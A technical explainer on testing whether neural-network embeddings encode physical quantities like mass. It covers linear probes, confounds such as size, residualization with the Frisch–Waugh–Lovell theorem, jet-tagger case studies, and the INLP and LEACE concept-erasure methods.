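# Removing confounds from learned representations and testing for directions that encode physical quantities

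## Embeddings, linear probes and confounds

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, a molecule or a jet (a spray of particles), into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Researchers study embeddings to find out which properties of the input they preserve. For a physical quantity such as mass, they usually test whether there is a direction in the embedding space along which objects get heavier. But mass usually varies with other properties. Heavy boxes tend to be large, heavy molecules tend to have many atoms, and the distant galaxies that a telescope can detect are mostly massive. A test that seems to find mass may instead have found one of these other properties, which are called confounds. Researchers have developed methods for removing a confound's influence and checking what remains.

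### What a linear probe measures

The length of an embedding depends on the network. One common version of DINOv3, an image network that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures, produces 768 numbers per image. ORB-v3, which predicts the forces between atoms in a material, produces 256 numbers for every atom at each of its layers, according to *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026). In most such studies the network is frozen, meaning that the researcher collects its embeddings without changing its trained weights.

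A linear probe is a linear regression from frozen embeddings to a quantity that the researcher already knows for each input. If x is the embedding and y the log mass, the probe predicts

ŷ = w · x + b,

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on one part of the data, often with a ridge penalty that discourages large weights, and scores the predictions on inputs that the fit never used. The usual score is the held-out R²,

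R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. Held-out scores can also fall below 0. When Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, carried probes from one cartoon style to another without recalibrating them, R² fell as low as −58.8.

Researchers keep the probe linear to limit what it can compute from the embedding. A more flexible probe could calculate a box's mass from an embedding that encodes the box's dimensions and material. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that a linear probe gives a direct readout of what is already linearly available.

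The weights also define a direction, the unit vector w/‖w‖. Moving an embedding along this direction changes the predicted mass, while moving it at right angles leaves the prediction unchanged. It is natural to then call this vector the network's mass direction. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), for instance, treats a better linear-probe score as a sign that the physical quantity is better represented linearly.

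That step conflates the claim that a linear readout of mass exists with the stronger claim that mass is among the main axes along which embeddings vary. Kutluozen and colleagues measured both properties for position, using 20,000 cartoon scenes in which they knew where every figure was. Probes on DINOv3 recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions accounted for only 18% of the variance of the embeddings. A linear readout also reveals little about what training contributed, since a wide enough network with random weights admits one for almost any smooth property of its input. In the same scenes, probes on a DINOv3 with random weights reached an R² of 0.33, and 0.66 once they tuned the ridge penalty. A readout does not show whether the network uses the quantity to produce its own output.

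Some quantities need more than one direction to encode them. Joseph and colleagues found that a video network's embeddings encode the heading of a moving ball in a circular arrangement across dozens of dimensions. Mass is a single number that does not wrap around as an angle does, so one direction is at least a reasonable guess.

Probe scores for mass can be high for reasons that have little to do with the network. Mehta and Baviskar (2026), in *CALIPER*, simulated boxes of 0.15 to 0.75 kg that a puck strikes and sends sliding across a table. With a fixed camera, a probe for log mass scored 0.965 on V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. It scored 0.757 on the image network DINOv2, 0.762 on a network with random weights, and 0.983 on the raw pixels, which was higher than on any trained network in the comparison.

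### How a probe reads mass from size

Suppose a camera photographs closed boxes in a warehouse from a fixed distance, and the embedding of each photograph records only the box's size. Larger boxes in the warehouse tend to be heavier, so a linear probe fitted by least squares to predict mass will give the size coordinate a positive weight and predict mass fairly well on new boxes from the same warehouse. Testing on held-out boxes will not reveal that the probe relies on size, because size and mass are correlated there just as they are in the training set. The failure becomes visible only with boxes of equal size but different mass, such as one full of pillows and one full of books, for which the probe predicts the same mass.

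Mass and volume are strongly correlated in ordinary objects. Peters, Balzer and Shams (2015), in *Smaller = Denser, and the Brain Knows It*, collected volumes and weights for 195 man-made objects that people can lift, such as staplers, shoes and coffee mugs. Larger objects were heavier, but less than proportionally, because smaller ones were denser. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, pooled these objects with 28 natural ones from the same study and found a correlation of 0.67 between log mass and log volume. A linear probe for log mass would therefore reach an R² of 0.45 (0.67 squared) on these objects if the embedding encoded only their exact log volume.

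Standley, Sener and colleagues (2017), in *image2mass*, give an idea of how much size can contribute to predicting mass. They used about 150,000 photographs of Amazon products. Scale is hard to judge from these, since a toy car can look just like a real one. Their simplest method predicted a product's mass from the products with the most similar frozen-network features. On the test products, its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.36 with the true log mass. When they instead used the same features to predict mass per unit of bounding-box volume and multiplied the result by the listed dimensions, the squared correlation rose to 0.72.

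A nuisance variable is a measured variable whose influence the analyst wants to remove, either by regressing it out or by erasing all linear information about it from the embedding. It is a confound when its relation to both the embedding and mass lets a probe predict mass even if the embedding doesn't encode mass. Size in the warehouse is one such confound.

Epidemiologists use the related term "confounder" more strictly. Traditionally, a confounder was any variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, call this definition inadequate because controlling for some variables that meet it introduces bias. They propose instead that a confounder must belong to some minimal set of variables that together remove the confounding when controlled for. The same problem can arise with embeddings, so a variable's association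 with both mass and the embedding is a reason to investigate the variable, but is not enough to justify removing it.

### Five roles a third variable can play

How to handle a third variable depends on why it is related to mass. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to determine whether controlling for a variable brings an estimate closer to the true effect of X on Y or takes it further away. Here X is the object's mass and Y is the embedding. A probe predicts mass from the embedding, but this doesn't change the causal diagram.

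A *common cause* influences mass and, by a separate route, something else that the embedding records. Material, for example, affects both an object's density and its appearance. Aluminium has a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, wood about 0.7 and expanded polystyrene 0.1 (figures from Bays), and each looks different. An embedding that records only surface sheen will therefore predict mass to some degree. This is the textbook confounder, and the standard treatment is to control for it, for instance by comparing objects of the same material.

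Some correlations arise from how the sample was selected. A survey that detects only galaxies above a fixed apparent brightness misses intrinsically faint ones at large distances. This is called Malmquist bias, and *Studying distant galaxies* (2017) describes it as probably the best known selection effect. *Radio--Far infrared correlation in "blue cloud" galaxies with 0&lt;z&lt;1.2* (2015) uses a survey in which the nearest group includes galaxies down to about 0.2 times the Milky Way's luminosity, while the farthest includes only those above about 25 times. More luminous galaxies generally have more stellar mass, so distance predicts stellar mass within the catalogue. An embedding that encodes only how distance has changed a galaxy's appearance will therefore seem to encode stellar mass.

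The same mechanism makes two unrelated diseases negatively correlated among hospital patients when either one is enough for admission (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The most direct remedy is to set a luminosity cutoff high enough that the survey is complete at every distance. If that isn't possible, controlling for distance can block the path that selection opened. The details depend on the selection cut. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2024) revises the standard correction because its galaxies had to pass a limit on stellar mass instead of brightness.

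The amount of milk in a closed carton is a *cause of mass* that a photograph doesn't show. As Standley and colleagues remark, an empty carton looks the same as a full one. In a video of a hand pushing cartons, the milk can affect the embedding only through the mass, so there is no confounding path to block. Controlling for the fill level would remove most of the variation in mass that the probe needs. Cinelli and colleagues show that controls of this kind can reduce precision and, in linear models with an unmeasured confounder, amplify the confounder's bias. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) allows adjustment for any earlier variable that is a direct or indirect cause of X, of Y or of both. For a probe, avoiding such controls seems safer, because they remove the variation in mass that the probe is testing for.

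Mass may reach the embedding only through one of its *consequences*. In Mehta and Baviskar's simulation, a box's colour and dimensions are independent of its mass, so no single frame reveals the mass, but the video conveys it through how far the box slides. An analyst who controlled for slide distance would block that channel and might wrongly conclude that the embedding holds nothing about mass. Slide distance is a mediator, so an analyst estimating the total effect of mass should not control for it. The analyst should control for friction instead, because friction also shortens the slide, and an embedding could encode slide distance without distinguishing a heavy box from a rough one.

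Mass is density times volume, so volume is related to mass by definition, which is a closer relation than cause. Log mass equals log density plus log volume, so subtracting log volume from log mass leaves log density. An analyst who does this is asking about density instead of mass. That may be the more interesting question if the aim is to learn whether the embedding encodes anything beyond size, but a negative answer would not show that the embedding lacks information about mass.

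Correlations alone do not determine which of these roles a variable plays. They can be the same whether distance predicts mass because of the survey's brightness limit or because galaxies really were more massive at earlier times. Knowledge of how the data arose has to come from outside the regression, and Cinelli and colleagues call it indispensable in every case they consider.

### One embedding of size and one of mass

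A small numerical example makes the problem exact. Take a large population of boxes, and let c be the log size and m the log mass of a box, each standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Let their correlation be 0.8, somewhat higher than the 0.67 that Bays found for everyday objects. Log mass then splits into two parts,

m = 0.8c + 0.6d,

where d has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with c. It stands for whatever makes a box heavier or lighter than its size suggests, such as its contents. Now let two networks each produce an embedding with a single coordinate:

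A = c + noise

B = m + noise

The noise in both embeddings has variance 0.2 and is independent of size and mass. Embedding A does not depend on d, so it contains no information about mass beyond what size implies. Embedding B contains mass with a little noise added.

With one predictor and plenty of data, the R² of the best linear probe is the squared correlation between the predictor and the target, which is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Log mass has variance 1, and each embedding has variance 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The noise adds nothing to the covariances, so the covariance of A with m is that of c with m, or 0.8, and the covariance of B with m is 1. The probes for mass therefore score

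R² from A = 0.8² / 1.2 = 0.64 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

R² from B = 1² / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

A probe on embedding A therefore explains more than half of the variance in log mass, even though A encodes only size. A probe for size shows the reverse pattern, scoring 0.83 on A and 0.53 on B, so B appears to encode size.

The analyst cannot tell from the higher score which one is the embedding of mass, because the amount of noise in each embedding is unknown. If the noise in B had variance 0.875, B's R² for mass would be 1/1.875, or 0.53, the same as A's. Dissimilar embeddings also score about the same in practice. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports five image encoders that all reached an R² of about 0.55 on geometric measurements, although the similarity between their embeddings was as low as 0.41 on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling.

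The analyst needs a procedure to distinguish A from B using the embeddings and the measured sizes and masses, without knowing the two formulas that produced the embeddings.

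## Regressing a nuisance variable out

Residualizing a variable means subtracting the part of it that a regression on a nuisance variable predicts. For example, to test whether an embedding encodes a box's mass and not only its size, we can predict each box's mass from its size and subtract the prediction. The remainder is how much heavier or lighter the box is than its size suggests. A probe should be unable to predict this remainder from an embedding that holds only size, but should predict part of it from an embedding that holds mass. The residual R² is the share of the remainder's variance that the probe explains on held-out data.

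### The least-squares residual

Let y be the variable to residualize and c the nuisance variable. Least squares picks the constant a and the slope g that make the sum of (y − a − gc)² as small as possible. The slope is

g = cov(c, y) / var(c),

and the residual is

ỹ = y − a − gc.

On the data behind the fit, the residual averages 0 and is uncorrelated with c. If some correlation remained, a slightly different slope would predict y better, and g would not be the least-squares slope. For the boxes, the slope of log mass on log size is 0.8, so the residual mass is

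m̃ = m − 0.8c = 0.6d,

which has a variance of 0.36. Size accounts for the other 64% of the variance in log mass.

With several nuisance variables, it is easier to use matrices. Let C have one row per box, one column per nuisance variable and a column of ones for the constant, and let y now stand for the whole column of masses. Then

ỹ = My, where M = I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by M removes everything that a linear regression on C can predict. It turns C itself into zeros (MC = 0), and it leaves a column unchanged if that column is orthogonal to every column of C. The same matrix residualizes an embedding. If X has one embedding per row, then MX contains the residualized embeddings, which amounts to running a separate regression for each coordinate (768 of them for the DINOv3 version described earlier).

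### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Instead of subtracting anything, the analyst could fit a single regression that predicts mass from the embedding and the nuisance variables together:

y = Cγ + Xβ + e,

where γ holds the nuisance coefficients, β the embedding's weights and e the errors. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem states that regressing My on MX gives exactly the same β. The name comes from papers by Frisch and Waugh in 1933 and by Lovell in 1963, although *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result back to Yule in 1907.

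The proof is short. Following *Bayesian Topic Regression for Causal Inference* (2021) and *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), take the fitted regression and multiply both sides by M:

My = MCγ + MXβ + Me.

The term MCγ disappears because MC = 0. Least squares also makes the errors e orthogonal to every column of C, so Me = e. This leaves

My = MXβ + e.

We still need to check that β is the least-squares solution of this new equation, which requires e to be orthogonal to the columns of MX. M is symmetric, so (MX)ᵀe = XᵀMe = Xᵀe, which is zero because the original regression also made e orthogonal to X. If no column of MX is a linear combination of the others, the solution is unique, so both regressions give the same β.

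The analyst can residualize the predictor and leave the target unchanged, since (MX)ᵀMy = (MX)ᵀy. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise states that only the predictor must be residualized.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the theorem gives a regression coefficient an algebraic meaning, as a slope between residuals. This is more modest than the common reading of the coefficient as the effect of one variable "with other conditions remaining the same". The proof doesn't depend on how the data arose, so the theorem holds for any dataset, but it gives no reason to think that size was the right variable to remove or that a straight line was the right way to remove it.

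Most probes use a ridge penalty, and the theorem's two regressions still agree if the penalty applies only to the embedding's weights. If it also shrinks the nuisance coefficients, the joint regression attributes too little to size, and the embedding's weights capture some of size's effect. Adding size as another column in a standard ridge probe therefore does not fully control for it.

The two-step procedure and the joint regression also make the same error on every held-out box if the analyst residualizes those boxes with the coefficients from the training set.

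Software that receives only the residuals will understate the uncertainty of β because it does not count the coefficients fitted during residualizing. According to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, multiplying the usual variance estimate by (n − L)/(n − K − L) corrects this, where n is the number of boxes, K the number of nuisance columns and L the number of embedding coordinates. With 100 boxes, 20 nuisance columns and one coordinate, the uncorrected standard errors are about 11% too small.

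### Residualizing the target, the embedding or both

An analyst can residualize the mass, the embedding or both. By the theorem, residualizing both or only the embedding gives the same weights as the joint regression, but residualizing only the mass gives different weights.

The difference is easiest to see for an embedding with a single coordinate x. Let ρ be the correlation between x and the nuisance variable c. The residual target ỹ is uncorrelated with c, so subtracting a multiple of c from x does not change its covariance with ỹ:

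cov(x, ỹ) = cov(x̃, ỹ).

A regression slope is this covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. With both sides residualized, the slope is

β = cov(x̃, ỹ) / var(x̃).

With only the target residualized, the covariance is the same but the denominator is var(x), which is larger. Since c accounts for a share ρ² of the variance of x, var(x̃) = (1 − ρ²) var(x), and therefore

target-only slope = (1 − ρ²) β.

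The residual R² shrinks by the same factor.

Embedding B from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. It equals log mass plus noise, or 0.8c + 0.6d + noise, and has a variance of 1.2. Its covariance with the residual mass 0.6d is 0.36. If the analyst residualizes only the mass, the probe scores

R² = 0.36² / (1.2 × 0.36) = 0.30.

Residualizing the embedding as well removes the term 0.8c, which leaves 0.6d + noise with a variance of 0.56. The score is now

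R² = 0.36² / (0.56 × 0.36) ≈ 0.64.

The squared correlation between B and size is 0.53, so the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.47, and 0.47 × 0.64 is 0.30, as before. The two calculations use the same residual mass, and their embeddings differ only in the size component of B. That component does not help predict the residual mass, so it acts as extra noise in the target-only probe.

Embedding A, which is size plus noise, scores 0 either way because neither size nor the noise is correlated with 0.6d. Residualizing therefore distinguishes the two embeddings, even when extra noise in B gives both a raw R² of 0.53. In that case, B still scores 0.19 with only the target residualized and 0.29 with both the target and the embedding residualized.

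Ecologists know this bias from studies of body condition, which is roughly how well fed an animal is for its size. A common index of condition is the residual from a regression of body mass on body length, which *New perspectives for estimating body condition from mass/length data* (Peig and Green, 2009) described as the dominant method in the field. If larger animals live where there is more food, an ecologist who regresses this index on food supply will underestimate the relation between food and condition, because the target has been residualized but the predictor has not. *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* (Freckleton, 2002) warned that regressing residuals gives biased estimates whenever the predictors are correlated, as they generally are in ecological data, and that multiple regression avoids this problem. An earlier article with the same main title, *On the misuse of residuals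 in ecology* (2001), criticized the related practice of comparing groups by their residuals, which it found in 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999.

Real embeddings have many coordinates, which can remove the bias. Suppose an embedding contains B in one coordinate and the exact log size c in another. A probe for the residual mass can give the size coordinate a negative weight and compute B − 0.8c, which is the residualized version of B. The target-only score rises from 0.30 to 0.64, even though c adds no information about what makes a box heavy for its size. If the second coordinate is instead the noisy embedding A, the probe can subtract size only imperfectly and scores 0.54. The table gives the R² for each case, calculated as before for a large population of boxes.

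| Embedding | Neither residualized | Mass only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (size plus noise) | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (mass plus noise) | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B and A together | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B and exact size | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The scores for residualizing only the embedding look low because they are fractions of the variance in the full log mass. Size accounts for 0.64 of that variance, and a residualized embedding can't predict that part. It explains 0.64 of the remaining 0.36, which is 0.23 of the total.

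The procedures can also yield different directions. For B and A together, residualizing both sides puts all the weight on B, while residualizing only the mass puts a weight of 0.54 on B and −0.36 on A. The two directions are about 34 degrees apart.

The three procedures can give different values of R², but they give the same answer on whether a linear probe finds anything beyond size. This is because the covariance between the embedding and the residual mass is zero in all of them or in none. An analyst who residualizes only the mass and compares two networks may rank one higher merely because it stores size in a separate coordinate. A paper that reports a residual R² should state which variables it residualized, since the same embedding of the same boxes could give 0.30, 0.23 or 0.64.

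### Polynomial and flexible nuisance models

Least squares guarantees only that the residual is uncorrelated with the nuisance variable as measured and entered in the regression. Forstmeier (2011), citing Green's 2001 critique of residuals, points out that residuals are uncorrelated with the particular measure of body size in the regression, but calls their apparent independence of size an illusion.

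One way for size to remain is through a curved relationship. Suppose that log mass rises faster than a straight line among the largest boxes, so that

m = 0.8c + 0.3q + 0.52d, with q = (c² − 1)/√2.

If c follows a normal distribution, q has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with c. Log mass still has a variance of 1, and a linear fit on size still explains 64% of it. But the residual now contains 0.3q, which depends only on size and makes up a quarter of the residual's variance (0.09 of 0.36). An embedding that encodes only the square of log size would reach a residual R² of 0.25.

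The simplest remedy is to add c² to the nuisance regression, and perhaps c³. These are extra columns in C, and the regression remains linear in its coefficients, so the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem still applies. With c² included, the residual in this example is 0.52d, and the embedding of squared size scores 0. Sometimes the regression also needs products of nuisance variables. If mass increases with size at one rate for foam and another for metal, a single slope will be wrong for both, and the residual will still depend on size within each material.

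A polynomial of fixed degree may not have the right shape. A cubic can also be far off outside the range of the training data, so it may assign large residuals to unusually big boxes for no physical reason. A more flexible approach estimates the average mass at each size, f(c), with a smooth curve, an ensemble of decision trees or a small neural network, and takes the residual

ỹ = y − f(c).

If f(c) is the true average at every size, the residual is uncorrelated with every function of size. An embedding that depends on size alone then scores 0, however it transforms size. To residualize the embedding as well, the analyst needs to estimate each coordinate's average at every size separately.

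A model flexible enough to fit the data closely will also fit the noise. In the extreme case, a curve that passes through the mass of every training box leaves residuals of zero, so the probe has nothing to learn. The analyst can guard against this by choosing the degree of the polynomial, or the smoothness of the curve, according to how well the fitted curve predicts the masses of boxes left out of the fit.

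### Why the regression uses training data only

Residualizing is part of the fitting, so it must also exclude the test boxes. If the analyst runs the nuisance regression on the whole dataset before splitting it, the masses of the test boxes influence the slope g, which determines the residuals the probe trains on.

Including the test boxes in the regression would also distort their residuals. Least squares fits some of the noise in the data, so the residuals of the boxes used in the fit are too small compared with those of new boxes. With 20 coefficients and 100 boxes, their average squared value is typically 20% below the variance of the true deviations. The difference is negligible for a straight line fitted to thousands of boxes, but it matters for flexible models and small samples.

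The correct order is to split the data, estimate the nuisance coefficients on the training boxes, and use these coefficients to compute residuals for both the training and test boxes. In cross-validation, the analyst repeats the nuisance regression on the training data of each split. The test residuals usually still correlate slightly with size by chance, but this is not a reason to refit the regression on them.

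### Shape observables beyond jet mass

Particle physicists have applied residualizing to jet taggers, networks that identify which kind of particle produced a jet. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a small transformer to distinguish top-quark jets from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons, then asked which measures of a jet's shape the network encoded. Mass is the nuisance variable because heavier jets tend to have different shapes.

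The shape measures included D₂, which is sensitive to whether a jet's energy is concentrated in two clumps, and τ₃₂, which concerns three clumps. A top quark decays into three quarks, two of which come from an intermediate particle, the W boson. Rai and Ganguly fitted ridge probes at each layer of the network, using 7,000 simulated jets for fitting and 3,000 others for testing. The best probe for D₂ reached an R² of 0.903, compared with 0.660 for τ₃₂.

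Jet mass could have produced the gap between the probe scores for D₂ and τ₃₂. It explains 59% of the variance in D₂ but only 26% of the variance in τ₃₂, and a linear probe can predict it from most layers with an R² of about 0.97. A network that encoded mass and little else would therefore appear to encode D₂ better than τ₃₂. To rule this out, Rai and Ganguly fitted a cubic polynomial in jet mass to each shape measure, using only the training jets, and probed for the residuals. The best scores fell to 0.807 for D₂ and 0.531 for τ₃₂, so the gap widened from 0.243 to 0.276. They conclude that jet mass does not explain the gap.

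The result is good evidence that the network encodes a larger share of what remains of D₂ than of what remains of τ₃₂. But the two residual scores are shares of different amounts, because mass leaves about 41% of the variance in D₂ unexplained and about 74% of the variance in τ₃₂. Multiplying these percentages by the residual scores shows that the probes recover mass-independent variation equal to about 33% of the original variance of D₂ and 39% of that of τ₃₂. The widening of the gap between the scores therefore does not mean that the network holds more mass-independent information about D₂ in absolute terms.

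Rai and Ganguly write that they residualized "both observables", meaning the two shape measures. They left the embeddings unchanged. This probably matters little in the later layers, because a probe that can predict mass so accurately can also subtract most of it. In the box example, adding a coordinate that predicts size with an R² of 0.97 brings the target-only score to 0.62, close to the 0.64 from residualizing both sides. The two scores may differ more for jets, since a cubic also includes the square and cube of mass, which the embeddings may not encode as well as mass itself.

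The choice could matter more when comparing layers. Before the first attention layer, the probe for mass scores only 0.88, and the residual score for D₂ is 0.368. One layer later, these scores rise to 0.97 and 0.767. Some of the increase in the residual score may come from the probe subtracting mass better, and the rest from new information about shape. Residualizing the embeddings too would show how much each contributes.

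### Jet width beyond particle count

Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, studied a network that separates quark jets from gluon jets and represents each jet as an embedding of 64 numbers. They calculated the embeddings' principal components instead of fitting probes. These components are the uncorrelated directions along which the embeddings vary most, and they compared each jet's position along them with known physical quantities.

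The main component follows the number of particles in the jet (its multiplicity) and also appears to follow jet width, which measures how far the jet's momentum spreads from its axis. Vent and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.63 between the component and width. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when two quantities put the jets in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Very wide jets also had extreme positions along the component more often than a Gaussian relationship would produce.

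Gluon jets tend to be wider and contain more particles than quark jets, so the main component's apparent link to width could have come from multiplicity. Vent and colleagues subtracted width from a multiple of multiplicity, choosing the multiple that minimized the linear correlation between the result and multiplicity. This new variable is the residual from a least-squares regression of width on multiplicity, with the sign reversed. Kendall's τ between the main component and the new variable was only 0.06, and the excess of extreme cases almost disappeared. They conclude that multiplicity accounts for essentially all of the strong correlation between the main component and width.

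Removing multiplicity also made it clearer where the network encodes width. Vent and colleagues report how much information the variables would share if their relationship were Gaussian, which can be converted into correlations. When multiplicity was regressed out of width, width's correlation with the main component fell from about 0.74 to 0.12, while its correlation with the second component rose from about 0.59 to 0.84. They then regressed both multiplicity and the residualized width out of a measure of how evenly a jet's particles share its momentum, and that measure's correlation with the third component rose from about 0.31 to 0.64.

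The evidence that width is gone from the main component is weaker for nonlinear relationships. Vent and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are fully independent. The mutual information between width and the main component fell from 0.64 to 0.21 nats, still far above the 0.007 nats that the remaining linear correlation would imply, probably because they subtracted only a straight line. The main component is nearly a measure of multiplicity, so it would still be related to the residual if width depended on multiplicity along a curve, or if width varied more among jets with many particles.

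Vent and colleagues residualized width but not the main component, so the factor 1 − ρ² applies here too. By their figures, multiplicity accounts for about 90% of the main component's variance, so the factor is roughly 0.1. The residualized width explains about 1.4% of the component's total variance, which would be about 14% of the variance that multiplicity does not explain. That estimate is fragile, because even a slight remaining correlation between the residualized width and multiplicity could produce the whole 1.4%. The study shows convincingly that the main component mostly reflects multiplicity, but it leaves open whether the small remainder is related to width.

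## Erasing all linear trace of a nuisance variable

Residualizing an embedding means subtracting the part that the nuisance variable predicts, such as the part predicted by a box's size, so the analyst must know that variable for every input. Linear erasure transforms the embedding so that no linear probe can predict the nuisance variable from the result. The analyst needs measured sizes to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to the embeddings of unmeasured boxes, because applying it requires only the embedding.

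Most erasure methods come from research on language, where the aim is often to stop a classifier from using a person's gender or race. They also work for continuous variables such as size, with some restrictions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One way to erase size is to fit a probe for it and delete the direction that the probe uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

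1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the nuisance variable from the embeddings, or a linear regression if the variable is continuous. Let w be its weights.
2. Replace each embedding x with x − w(w · x)/‖w‖², which sets its component along w to zero.
3. Fit a new probe to the projected embeddings, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

One round of projection is rarely enough. In an embedding whose two coordinates are A (size plus noise) and B (mass plus noise) from the earlier example, the best linear probe for log size is 0.7A + 0.2B, with an R² of 0.86. Projecting out this direction leaves a single coordinate proportional to 0.2A − 0.7B, on which a new probe for size still has an R² of 0.31. A second round removes that coordinate too, which erases the whole embedding, including B's information about mass.

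Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased of 150,000 common words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still recovered the gender bias with 85.0% accuracy, which the researchers expected because INLP removes only linear information.

They also warn that erasure applies to a dataset as a whole, so gender may be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. A coordinate that rises with size among foam boxes and falls with size among metal ones can be uncorrelated with size overall, yet a probe fitted only to the foam boxes would recover size from it. To reduce this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes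 global erasure from a constraint that must hold within each group.

### Damage from relying on a probe

INLP assumes that a probe for size finds the features that encode size, but in the box example the probe also gave B a weight of 0.2, because B's correlation with size helps average out the noise in A. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier may use correlated features even when they cannot improve its accuracy.

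Their proof assumes conditions that favour the probe, in which the concept to remove and the main task have separate coordinates and the concept's coordinates alone are enough to classify it perfectly. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the task coordinates help to separate those examples, the probe gives some weight to these coordinates too. Projecting out the resulting direction mixes the two sets of coordinates, so the ones that encoded only the task now also depend on the concept. Further rounds of projection shrink the embeddings and can eventually reduce them to zero.

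Kumar and colleagues tested this in practice by training classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers did not rely on it. Removing the concept should therefore leave their accuracy unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence and the concept was the sentence's length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance (50%), and did so sooner when the task and concept labels were more strongly correlated. The same happened when the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the concept was the presence of negation words, except when the labels were uncorrelated.

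Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the sentence-length dataset, with labels that agreed in 80% of examples, Kumar and colleagues found that changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% in the round when accuracy began to drop. The shift was smaller before the removal began, so INLP had made the classifier more dependent on the concept it was meant to remove.

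A probe for mass may score worse after INLP because the projections damaged real information about mass, so a drop does not prove that the original score came from size. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways.

### The zero-covariance theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a linear probe can predict a nuisance variable no better than a constant guess if and only if every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with that variable. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition in one step, which makes repeated probing unnecessary.

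For a continuous variable and squared error, the theorem follows from ordinary regression. If some coordinate covaries with size, a regression on that coordinate alone predicts size better than the average does. If none does, no weighted sum of coordinates covaries with size, so the best linear probe has weights of zero and always predicts the average.

The result is stronger for categories such as material, because it covers every convex loss function, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. The covariance between a coordinate and the indicator for a category is

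P(category) × (average in the category − overall average),

so zero covariance means that all categories have the same average embedding. Now take any linear probe. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss within a category is at least the loss it would have if it gave its average prediction to every member. When the categories have the same average embedding, their average predictions are also the same, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the averages differ, a logistic classifier can always lower its cross-entropy by moving its weights away from zero.

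For continuous variables, the theorem applies only to squared error and metrics based on it, such as the usual held-out R². Suppose an embedding records only whether a box is foam or metal, and the two materials have the same average size but different median sizes. The embedding is uncorrelated with size, yet a probe that minimizes absolute error can predict each material's median and beat a constant guess. For categories, the theorem does not cover rank-based metrics such as AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group averages are equal.

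### The LEACE projection

Let s be the vector of covariances between the embedding's coordinates and size. Multiplying the embedding by a matrix P changes these covariances to Ps, so P erases size exactly when Ps = 0. Many matrices do this, and LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding, and W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. Q projects onto Ws, the only direction in the whitened space that is correlated with size, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the linear information about size. Belrose and colleagues prove that this transformation minimizes the mean squared change to the embeddings, however the coordinates are weighted.

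With one nuisance variable, the formula has a simpler reading. Let ĉ(x) = sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which is the least-squares probe's prediction of log size relative to the average. The formula then becomes

r(x) = x − s ĉ(x) / var(ĉ).

The vector s/var(ĉ) contains the slopes from regressing each coordinate on ĉ. LEACE therefore residualizes the embedding on the *predicted* size instead of the measured size, so it can work on unmeasured boxes.

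INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights, Σ⁻¹s, whereas the theorem requires deleting the direction of s. These directions usually differ when the coordinates are correlated. For A and B, the weights are (0.7, 0.2) but the covariances s are (1, 0.8). Deleting the direction of s leaves one coordinate, 0.8A − B, in which the size terms cancel. A probe for size scores 0 on this coordinate, and a probe for the residual mass scores 0.52.

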